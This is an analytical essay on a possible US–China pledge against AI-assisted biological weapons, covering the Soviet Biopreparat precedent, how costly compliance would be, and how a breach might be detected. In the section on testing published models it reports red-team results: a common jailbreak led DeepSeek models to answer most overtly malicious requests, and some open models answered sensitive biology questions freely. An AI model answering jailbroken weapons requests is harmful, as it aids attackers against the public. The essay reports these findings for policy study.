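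Exemptions for trusted scientists reduce the burden further, but someone has to decide whom to trust. According to Paxton, Anthropic judged its suspicious cases partly by the user's country, the credibility of their institution and whether they had hidden their identity or location. These clues are sensible, but they favour well-known Western laboratories over new ones and over scientists in countries that American companies distrust. If an American company refused a Chinese vaccine researcher, both the researcher and the Chinese government might see little difference between a biosecurity rule and an export control.

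The burden of a promise on open-weight models is less evenly shared. A developer that withholds a model loses the users, income and influence that publishing it would have brought, and outside scientists lose a tool they could have run and adapted themselves. Roytburg writes that Beijing is courting the rest of the world with open-source AI, whereas the leading American companies mostly sell access to models that run on their own computers. A strict rule on publication would therefore restrict China more, unless its developers could meet it by leaving dangerous material out of training. Brookings lists how to treat open-source models among the questions that the dialogue has yet to settle.

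Leaving material out of training also limits a model's medical uses, because medicine draws on the same biology. A model trained on little material about dangerous viruses will be less useful to someone designing a treatment for them. Developers could keep a fuller version for approved users, but they would then have to guard it against theft.

An honest government that pledged not to use AI in its own biological weapons work should lose little more than some early research, and perhaps some studies of what an enemy might do. If the pledge exempted defensive studies, the government could keep most of that work, but the pledge would add much less to the BWC.

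## What would a state lose if its rival secretly broke an AI bioweapons pledge?

A state could suffer badly if its rival secretly broke an AI bioweapons pledge, but going without its own safeguards would rarely have made it safer. The rival might use AI in a secret weapons programme, leave its public models unguarded, or publish open-weight models that help people make weapons. Only the secret programme closely resembles the Soviet case. The other two breaches would mainly help terrorists and other third parties, who do not need a weapon that works on a battlefield.

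### A secret state weapons programme

Suppose China and the United States both promised not to use AI in biological weapons work, and one of them secretly used it anyway in a closed laboratory. The cheater would presumably want what the Soviet General Staff wanted, a weapon its enemy did not know about. AI might save its scientists time, and it might let a smaller staff do the work, which would make the secret easier to keep. In a war, the weapon could harm the other state's soldiers, civilians and allies. The cheater's own citizens would be at risk even in peacetime, as the people of Sverdlovsk were.

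The state that kept its pledge could respond by starting its own AI-assisted weapons programme. It would then be breaking the BWC too, and if it had nuclear weapons, it would gain about as little as the United States would have gained by cheating in the Cold War. It could already use AI to design vaccines and detect outbreaks without breaking any promise, and running its own weapons laboratory would teach it little about its rival's.

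The faithful state could also remove the safeguards from its public models, but this would probably help the cheater, because the rival's weapons scientists would want to use those models if they were better than their own country's. Brookings reported in July 2026 that the American government was still restricting Anthropic's Mythos 5 to approved users in the United States. Such limits slightly hinder a foreign state programme, although a determined government might steal a model or use false accounts.

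Governments seem to agree that they would gain little by copying a cheater. Cross and Carus (2025), in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, write that no state threatened by another's suspected programme has recently begun one of its own, despite all the accusations. They also think intelligence agencies would usually miss a small covert programme, which weakens this evidence. But the United States did not begin a programme either when it discovered the Soviet violation.

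### Public models without safeguards

A government might promise to make its companies guard their models and then not enforce the rule. It would gain no weapon, but its companies would save the cost of screening, release models sooner and attract users who dislike refusals. The breach might not be deliberate, since an understaffed regulator would produce the same result. Unlike the Soviet violation, which took a decision by the Central Committee and tens of thousands of employees, this one would require only lax enforcement.

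A terrorist who got help from a Chinese model could attack Shanghai as easily as Chicago. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua CISS writes that small groups or even individuals might gain abilities that only advanced state laboratories used to have, and that neither country benefits from this. Her colleague Sun Chenghao suggests that the two countries should think of themselves as "co-risk bearers". Scott Bessent seems to share the concern. Brookings reports that after the May summit he said the two countries would agree on practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models".

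States may do too little about a danger even when they share it. A state whose companies skimp on safeguards keeps all the commercial benefit, while many of the possible victims live abroad. Its leaders may therefore spend too little on safeguards even if they sincerely fear terrorism. A pledge could help correct this.

Brookings recommends what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" action, in which each country adopts safety measures for its own reasons rather than in exchange for the other's. This works well for public models, because a country that safeguards its own models gets some protection whatever its rival does. It does less to prevent harm to foreigners, which a purely self-interested government would ignore.

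Lack of skill was the main obstacle for terrorists, so the usefulness of biological weapons in war hardly matters here. Leitenberg describes the two most serious attempts he knew of. Aum Shinrikyo tried from 1990 to 1994 but never obtained dangerous strains, and apparently could not work properly with the strains it had. Al-Qaida had apparently not begun laboratory work when American forces occupied Afghanistan.

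*AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks*, a 2024 report from the Washington think tank CNAS, named help for non-state actors as the most pressing concern about AI and biology. It also concluded that AI had made only a marginal difference by then. Models have improved a great deal since, and their developers now make stronger claims about how much the models could help someone who wanted to cause harm.

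### Open-weight models that help with weapons

The publisher of an open-weight model gains users and influence. According to Brookings, almost all Chinese models are open, because China wants its models embedded in technology at home and abroad. The United States does not restrict open models either, and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 said they have "geostrategic value". By making a pledge, both governments would therefore give up a little of the influence they currently want from open models.

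The secret part of this breach would be what the developer knew, since the model itself would be public. The developer might have tested the model, found that it could help with biological weapons, and published it anyway. Or it might have avoided testing the model so that it would not find out.

The effects of publication would also last longer than those of a public model without safeguards, since a company could perhaps restore the safeguards within a day of a complaint. A new government that regretted publication could do nothing about the copies already in circulation.

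The Soviet Union kept Biopreparat's discoveries secret, though, whereas a published model is available to the faithful state's vaccine researchers on the same day as to the cheater's. The cheater therefore gets no secret military advantage from publishing it. It might hope that a terrorist would use the model against its rival, but it could not choose the terrorist or the target.

The state that kept its pledge would not become safer by publishing its own dangerous model in response. It would lose some foreign business by holding back, but probably not much if the pledge covered only models that gave significant help with weapons when tested.

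### Do safeguards still help when the rival has none?

The best argument for dropping safeguards is that the rival's breach has made them pointless. If anyone can ask an unguarded Chinese model for help, refusals by American companies seem only to annoy honest scientists.

Suppose 100 people seek AI help to make a biological weapon in a year (all the numbers here are invented). When both countries guard their models, five of the 100 get useful help. If the rival leaves its public models unguarded, 60 people use those. The other 40 don't, perhaps because they can't register or fear the rival's police, and two of them get past the safeguards of the state that kept its pledge. If the rival publishes a dangerous open-weight model, 80 people use it, and one of the other 20 gets past the faithful state's safeguards.

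| Situation (invented figures) | People who get help | Extra people helped if the faithful state drops its safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Both states guard their models | 5 | 95 |
| Rival leaves its public models unguarded | 62 | 38 |
| Rival publishes a dangerous open-weight model | 81 | 19 |

The breach does great harm because 57 or 76 more people get AI help with biological weapons. But the state that kept the pledge would make matters worse by dropping its own safeguards, which would help another 38 or 19 people, respectively.

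The argument that the safeguards become pointless is still partly right. In the example, they stop only a fifth as many people after the rival publishes its model, but they obstruct as many honest scientists as before. The state that kept the pledge would have good reason to relax the most burdensome safeguards. If the rival's model were equally capable and reached all 100 people, the safeguards would stop nobody, and the whole burden of keeping them would be a loss from complying.

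Two of the example's assumptions could be badly wrong. It treats everyone who wants a weapon as equally dangerous, but the most capable people may also be the best at finding and running an unguarded model. In that case, the safeguards protect the public less than estimated. The example also treats the two countries' models as equally good. If the faithful state's models are better, its safeguards protect the public more than estimated, because they withhold help that nobody can get elsewhere.

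That second assumption matters for the United States. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says the United States has an advantage in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. American safeguards are therefore probably still useful even if China breaks the pledge, but they will become less useful each time an open-weight model catches up with the best guarded models.

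### Could AI make biological weapons more useful in war?

The case for keeping the pledge even if a rival state has a secret programme depends on biological weapons staying as limited as they have been. AI might change this by making them cheaper to design, more selective in whom they harm, or harder to trace.

Cheaper design would matter least to a great power. The Soviet Union could already afford its programme, and its generals had only a modest use for the weapons. Lower costs would matter more to countries that have never managed to build biological weapons. According to Cross and Carus, only about two dozen countries have organised programmes since 1900, with no more than ten active at once. Most had fewer than 100 staff and never possessed an effective weapon. AI might help a programme of that size succeed, so more states would have biological weapons, but the weapons would be no more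 useful to the strongest states.

Better targeting would be a bigger change. CNAS considers whether AI could in theory help advanced programmes produce weapons that affect only particular places or groups of people. States might then attack an enemy's food supply or health without endangering their own troops and populations. That danger has always been one of the strongest reasons not to use biological weapons. CNAS thinks removing it would dramatically change states' incentives, but calls the capability speculative and doubts that scientists can solve all the technical problems.

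Even a selective weapon would probably share the older weapons' other military drawbacks, such as delay and dependence on the weather. A commander would also have to trust a computer's prediction about a weapon that nobody could test realistically. The Soviet geneticists' most exotic creations apparently never became usable weapons. However, AI may eventually predict the behaviour of living things better than they could.

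AI would most plausibly raise the military utility of biological weapons by making attacks harder to attribute. Giordano warns of people who might use advanced biotechnology "to engineer plausible deniability". Cross and Carus are sceptical about large attacks but take covert ones seriously. They expect assassinations, sabotage and attacks on crops or livestock, probably combined with cyberattacks and disinformation. An attacker with such limited aims needs the victim to be unsure what happened, but does not need predictable effects over a large area.

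However, AI may also help investigators trace an outbreak. Three scholars in an NTI report argue that better attribution, along with transparency and accountability, would make states less inclined to pursue the weapons. If a victim could not identify its attacker, having germ weapons would not help it retaliate, so harder attribution increases the harm from the breach but adds almost nothing to what the victim loses by keeping the pledge.

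Leaders may also wrongly believe that AI has made biological weapons more useful. Cross and Carus argue that new technology does not by itself make states want these weapons, and that most states have avoided them because they saw little use for them. But they also note that influential scientists, such as Frederick Banting in Canada, Paul Fildes in Britain and Shiro Ishii in Japan, got some programmes started with only vague ideas of how anyone would use the results. Yuri Ovchinnikov did much the same in Moscow by promising a new science. An ambitious adviser today could make an even more attractive promise about AI, so a state might cheat for a weapon that turned out to be nearly useless.

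### Skill and organisation

Several scholars of past programmes doubt that AI will make biological weapons much easier to build. They argue that the work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing something and cannot fully write down. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University has interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she argues that the need for this skill, and for the ability to organise people who have it, limited these programmes much more than access to information or equipment did.

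Her best example is the factory at Stepnogorsk. The institute in Russia that had designed the Soviet anthrax weapon sent the factory detailed instructions and samples, but the staff could not make the weapon from them. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to local conditions took another three years. The whole effort took five, and the resulting weapon differed from the original. Since trained staff could not succeed with written instructions from the inventors, amateurs seem unlikely to succeed with written instructions from an AI.

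She distinguishes several kinds of tacit knowledge. One is personal, and a person may have it without knowing it. Another belongs to a team that has worked together and largely disappears when the team breaks up. A third lies in how an organisation arranges its work. No individual can have all of them, and a secret programme has particular trouble building them, because the rules that prevent leaks also stop colleagues from learning from one another.

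In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she adds two more cases. Vector, a Soviet institute founded in the 1970s, recruited excellent virologists from the nearby university city of Novosibirsk. They needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with experienced weapons scientists to train them. Veterans of the American programme, which had started with no such teachers, told her it took them about two decades. These are recollections, and people may exaggerate how hard their old jobs were. But some of her interviewees first told her that making a bioweapon was easy, then changed their minds as they talked her through the stages.

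Kathleen Vogel, who has also studied past weapons programmes, discusses using AI to detect secret ones in *AI and bio threat assessments*. She writes that AI works with information that people can quantify or codify, so it can't help judge the tacit side of weapons work. An AI model that advises a weapons maker would have a similar problem, because much of what the maker needs to know is unwritten.

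Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that safety assessments which rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. His case is a good counterexample to the claim that written information is never enough. But chemicals behave much more consistently than living organisms, and one man's bomb is weak evidence of how hard it is to run a weapons programme with many stages.

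In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Richard Moulange pointed to recent work in which scientists used AI to design viruses that infect only bacteria, some of which worked better than the best natural ones. This is impressive evidence about design, the stage at which AI is strongest. But the scientists were experts working in a proper laboratory, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's main criticism of current threat assessments is that they concentrate on this early stage and neglect the later ones.

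The University of Cambridge review *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* takes a position between the two camps. It suggests that AI may not transform the danger but could erode the barrier of tacit knowledge, especially as laboratories become more automated and standardised. That seems the most reasonable view at present, since automation reduces the need for laboratory skill. CNAS already worries about commercial laboratories that run experiments for remote customers, because not all of them check what the customers want.

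The 2025 trial with beginners mostly supports the sceptics. Its participants struggled to notice the models' mistakes, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would have predicted. Cross and Carus wrote in October 2025 that the effect of AI on less skilled people was "untested and unproven". The trial has since tested part of that effect, but only for beginners using older models.

The tacit-knowledge argument is less reassuring about states. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that AI may help experts diagnose problems in their experiments, although they would still have to check its answers in the laboratory. A government that already employs experienced weapons scientists could therefore benefit more from AI than one starting from nothing. Delay also offers little protection against a state that is willing to wait. Stepnogorsk was delayed by five years, but the Soviet violation lasted at least seventeen, and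 by the end the factory's estimated capacity was enormous.

Even a state that overcame every difficulty of production would end up where the Soviet Union was by the 1980s, with large numbers of biological weapons and few good uses for them. Keeping the pledge would put a nuclear power at a serious disadvantage only if AI gave its rival something that no existing weapon or defence could counter. Nothing published so far suggests that AI has done this, but a state that makes the pledge should keep checking.

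### Where the analogy fails

The United States lost little by giving up biological weapons because its other weapons could do most of the same things better. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on why rivals fail to cooperate, rates the strategic value of chemical and biological weapons as limited, and that of nuclear weapons as high but only military. It rates AI's value as extreme for both armies and economies, so a state that gave up AI in general would become poorer as well as weaker.

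The possible military loss is also different, because a state that kept a promise to limit AI while its rival secretly pulled far ahead could lose its nuclear deterrent. The United States could safely give up biological weapons because it still had nuclear ones. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes two advantages that a state with much more advanced AI might gain. It might subdue its rivals without upsetting nuclear deterrence, or it might overturn the nuclear balance and leave them at its mercy. Both possibilities are speculative.

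When the dump charged 30 dollars, the neighbour who promised not to burn her garden waste was right to sign unless the other neighbour was more than 85 per cent likely to cheat. If the dump charged 180 dollars, only slightly less than the 200 dollars of smoke damage, she would gain 20 dollars from signing with an honest neighbour and lose 180 with a dishonest one, so she should sign only if the chance of cheating was below 10 per cent. Similarly, a state can reasonably promise not to help people make biological weapons even if it distrusts its rival a good deal. It would need far more trust, or far better inspections, to promise to limit AI itself.

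Broader limits might still be worth the greater sacrifice if an unrestrained race would endanger both countries, because both would also gain much more by stopping it. The Soviet case cannot settle whether they are, because complying with that pledge meant giving up so little.

American and Chinese officials seem to see the difference. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that their planned talks and incident channel would not restrain AI development in either country or change the balance of power between them. In November, Bessent said the two countries should show how to combine competition with responsible leadership, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet.

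A carelessly drafted biological pledge could require large sacrifices. The same general models help people write software, treat patients and study viruses, and a model that improves at biology may also become more useful to a weapons maker. If the pledge required developers to stop making models better at biology, they would forgo medicines and income, and the comparison with the BWC would no longer hold. The loss stays small only if the pledge restricts particular kinds of help, and who can get it, while leaving developers free to improve their models in other ways.

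## Could a breach of an AI pledge be detected sooner than Biopreparat was?

A state that keeps a narrow AI bioweapons pledge gives up little, but it would still want early warning if its rival cheated, so that it could strengthen its defences. How early the warning came would depend mainly on the kind of breach. Outsiders can test a published model within weeks, but they might take as long to discover a state laboratory's secret use of a model as they took to learn the truth about Biopreparat.

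### Testing published models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests Chinese models and publishes the results. In September 2025 it reported on three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American ones. When CAISI staff used a common jailbreak, a way of presenting a request that makes a model ignore its safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI's announcement combined malicious requests of every kind in these figures, so they are a poor guide to biology in particular.

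CAISI's next reports did not fill this gap. Its December 2025 report covered the abilities and political censorship of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The following May, CAISI (2026) covered the abilities and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro. In July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute examined Kimi K3 and concentrated on cyberattacks.

The best official evidence on biology comes from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), about an open-weight model from a Beijing company. CAISI gave several models a private set of sensitive biological questions, and AI graders judged whether each answer fully complied. GLM-5.2 answered far more of the questions than the American models did, and in more detail, but it answered fewer than the other Chinese models in the test, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6.

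The American models had an advantage in this comparison because CAISI tested them with the separate filters that their developers add for the public. It tested the Chinese models without filters, which is how anyone who downloads them can run them. The results show what a user would encounter, but not which company trained its model more carefully. In Anzen Research's self-published audit of Kimi K3, by contrast, some refusal results reflected the filter of the service that hosted the model. CAISI also measured whether the models answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct, so a model that answered freely may still give little uplift if its answers were wrong.

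The research group FAR.AI seems to contradict CAISI about DeepSeek. In its *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro refused every direct harmful request, including biological ones, although its safeguards were easy to defeat. The most likely explanation is that the two groups asked different kinds of questions. A model can refuse a request that is plainly meant to kill people and still answer a sensitive question that a legitimate scientist might ask. An AI bioweapons pledge would have to define which questions count, or two honest testers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

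These results show how quickly outsiders can check an AI model. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and NIST (2026), the agency that houses CAISI, published the assessment 31 days later, on 17 July. By contrast, Western governments waited fourteen and a half years after the BWC took effect for a witness to the Soviet breach. The results do not show that China has broken a promise, because it has not made one that covers them.

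Early detection helps less with open-weight models because nobody can recall the copies or, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), ensure that they all receive safety updates. If a state that kept the pledge tests a model after publication, it learns only what it now has to defend against.

But testing can sometimes give a few months' notice. CAISI estimated in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. A month later, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced groups. If open Chinese models stay eight months behind and the gap is similar in biology, one of them might match Mythos 5 early in 2027. This is a rough guess, because CAISI did not measure laboratory biology. Still, a government that learns of a dangerous ability in a guarded model probably has some time to prepare before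 anyone can download a model that has it.

China would find it harder to check American models. Its scientists can test those sold to the public, but the American government has limited Mythos 5 to approved users in the United States. Chinese scientists also have reason to distrust CAISI's verdicts. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, introduced the DeepSeek results by declaring that "American AI dominates". And because CAISI keeps its biological questions private, presumably for safety, Chinese scientists cannot repeat its test exactly. If the two countries made a pledge, they would need a set of questions that both trusted.

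### A model inside a state laboratory

A state laboratory that uses AI in secret publishes nothing for outsiders to test. It may not need unusual buildings or equipment, and from outside it would look like an ordinary research institute, much as Biopreparat looked like a branch of the drug industry.

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements deal with a different problem. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods for detecting training runs and data centres that break agreed limits. A country could use five of them without its rival's permission: satellite images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The last two would have chips report their location or how they are used. Wasil and colleagues say no single method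 is foolproof, but expect each to cover some of the others' weaknesses.

These methods suit large projects, because a big data centre gives off heat, draws a lot of electricity and needs thousands of advanced chips. They would mostly miss a bioweapons laboratory, because getting help from a trained model takes a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to train it. Only whistleblowers, and inspectors who can question staff and read documents, would be likely to discover what the laboratory was doing.

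Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concluded that many of the ideal technical checks were not yet feasible but that physical inspections of data centres could often replace them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, proposes six layers of verification for large-scale AI development and deployment. It warns that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same.

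That warning applies much less to a biological pledge, which requires little sacrifice. Verification is most needed for broad limits on AI, and it is also most feasible there because satellites and electricity meters can help.

### Accidents, defectors, spies and inspectors

The Soviet programme came to light through an accident, defectors, intelligence work and, much later, inspections. These would give mixed results in detecting an AI-assisted programme.

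| Route | What it yielded about the Soviet programme | What it might yield about a state laboratory using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | A disputed outbreak in 1979 | An outbreak, but only once the work involved real organisms |
| Defector | The purpose of nominally civilian institutes | The purpose of the work, if somebody talks |
| Intelligence | Suspicion, mainly of military sites | Suspicion, and possibly copies of computer records |
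| Inspection | Visits to civilian sites, from 1991 | Interviews and records, if the state agrees |

An accidental leak would give little warning, because it could happen only after scientists had moved from computer work to handling dangerous organisms. Investigators could learn more from a leak now than in 1979, as later genetic studies of the Sverdlovsk victims suggest. They might still struggle to prove that AI had played a part, but an outbreak traced to a weapons laboratory would point to a breach of the BWC. The government responsible could also claim the outbreak was natural, as Soviet officials did when they blamed infected meat.

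A defector would be the best source, as Pasechnik was, but a small programme has few potential defectors. Suppose each person who knows a programme's purpose has a one in 1,000 chance each year of revealing it to foreigners (an invented figure). If 1,000 people know, the chance that at least one talks is about 63 per cent a year. If only 30 know, it is about 3 per cent a year, and about 35 per cent over the fourteen and a half years it took for Pasechnik to defect. If AI allowed a state to employ fewer scientists, it would make defection less likely, and defection was the most effective way of detecting the Soviet programme.

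Wasil and colleagues suggest encouraging whistleblowers with legal protection, anonymous channels, rewards and regular in-person interviews. They cite an American programme for reporting financial crimes, through which three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch received $83 million. That programme works because the government wants to hear about the crimes, but a scientist in a secret state laboratory would have to inform a foreign government and perhaps leave home for good. The idea is more promising for companies, where an employee might know that managers had published a model after tests showed it could help with weapons, a fact outsiders would never discover by testing the model themselves.

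Intelligence agencies might be better able to learn a laboratory's purpose than they were in the 1970s, because computers often keep records. Satellites still cannot show why a laboratory is doing its research, but an agency that copied scientists' exchanges with an AI model could read what they wanted in their own words. That would be better evidence of purpose than Western governments had before 1989. But the agency would first have to pick the right laboratory, and American agencies largely overlooked Biopreparat.

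American officials' public statements about China today resemble their early suspicions of the Soviet Union. The Washington Times (2025) quotes Bonnie Jenkins, then the under secretary of state for arms control, on "compliance concerns" about Chinese research on pharmaceutical-based agents and toxins. The research could have peaceful or military uses. Her statement falls well short of proving that China is making weapons.

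AI companies could also provide evidence, a source that had no equivalent in the Soviet case. A scientist who uses a foreign company's model through an account leaves a record of the questions with that company. Anthropic has banned users over suspicious biological work. But a state that ran its own model would leave no such record abroad.

Inspectors could look for similar records inside a laboratory. Wasil and colleagues would let them interview an AI developer's staff, audit documents and perhaps review code, but acknowledge that governments may find this intrusive. The BWC gives no one the right to carry out such inspections, and the visits of the 1990s ended because Russia would not open its military laboratories. Even inspectors who got in would have to judge what the work was for, since a team designing a vaccine may ask a model many of the same questions as a team that wants a weapon.

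### The American proposal to verify the BWC with AI

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The United States had rejected the draft verification protocol in 2001 and had shown little interest in verification since. Fluegel (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, called the declaration unexpected, and NTI welcomed the attention from a head of state.

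Very little followed. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a blog post by someone who has attended BWC meetings for 29 years, reports that the White House published no plan. The American delegation submitted no working paper to the BWC talks that December. Instead, it held a lunchtime event on the 15th, with Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, as the main speaker. The event's flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" among the questions for discussion.

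DiNanno suggested that AI could help governments complete their annual declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect outbreaks early and work out who caused them. He also said AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures", but he did not describe any. He returned to verification in his final paragraph but did not connect it with AI. When an audience member asked how to make AI ready for verification and keep people's confidence in it, the speakers avoided the question.

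Some of these uses are sensible, but AI can analyse only the information it is given. Software could have compared the Soviet Union's 1987 declaration of five military laboratories with Soviet publications, purchases and budgets. It might have found, as the Defense Intelligence Agency did, that the defence ministry was paying civilian microbiological institutes. That would have helped inspectors choose which sites to visit, but the BWC had no inspectors, and Moscow would have been unlikely to accept findings from American software.

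The official negotiations have been slow too. The working group on strengthening the BWC failed to finish its report in December 2025. The members' annual meeting, planned for three days that month, lasted only one because Russia blocked the agenda. The draft report included a proposal for a new group to develop verification measures, possibly including legally binding ones.

The working group had five days of negotiation left by 1 September 2026, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). It had to agree on recommendations in seven areas, one of them compliance and verification, for a review conference in 2027. Delegates had made progress on a mechanism for reviewing new science but still disagreed sharply about controls on transferring materials and technology. Even if they adopted the draft idea on verification, the first result would be another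 round of talks, so inspectors with a right of entry are probably years away at best.

### Protections that work without detection

A state that cannot detect a secret programme can still limit the damage from an attack by diagnosing the disease quickly. Doctors in Sverdlovsk took a week to recognise anthrax. If they had recognised it sooner, they could have given antibiotics to more people in time, even without knowing anything about Compound 19.

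Disease surveillance, the routine collection of reports and samples to find outbreaks early, makes such a delay less likely. It can detect outbreaks whether they come from a foreign army, a terrorist, a laboratory accident or nature, so a country benefits from it even if nobody ever attacks. But it has to be accurate. Expensive American air samplers produced 56 false alarms, which wasted officials' time.

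Vaccines are less dependable against a secret programme because they have to match the disease. Existing vaccines should help against older agents, and the Soviet stockpiles apparently contained only those. For a new agent, a country would need to develop and make a vaccine quickly. AI may speed up the early stages, but the vaccine would still come too late for people infected on the first day. Masks and filtered air do not have to match the agent, but they help only people who are using them when it arrives.

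DNA-synthesis screening, in which sellers of genetic material check orders and customers, works before anyone has made a weapon. It would still be useful after a rival had published a dangerous open-weight model. It offers much less protection against a state, which could make its own material.

International help after an attack is less certain. Article VII of the BWC obliges members to assist a country that a violation has put in danger, but only if the Security Council decides that this has happened. A permanent member accused of the attack could veto that decision, just as it could veto an investigation. Other countries could still send doctors and medicine, but a government could not count on this, so it would have to build most of its defences at home.
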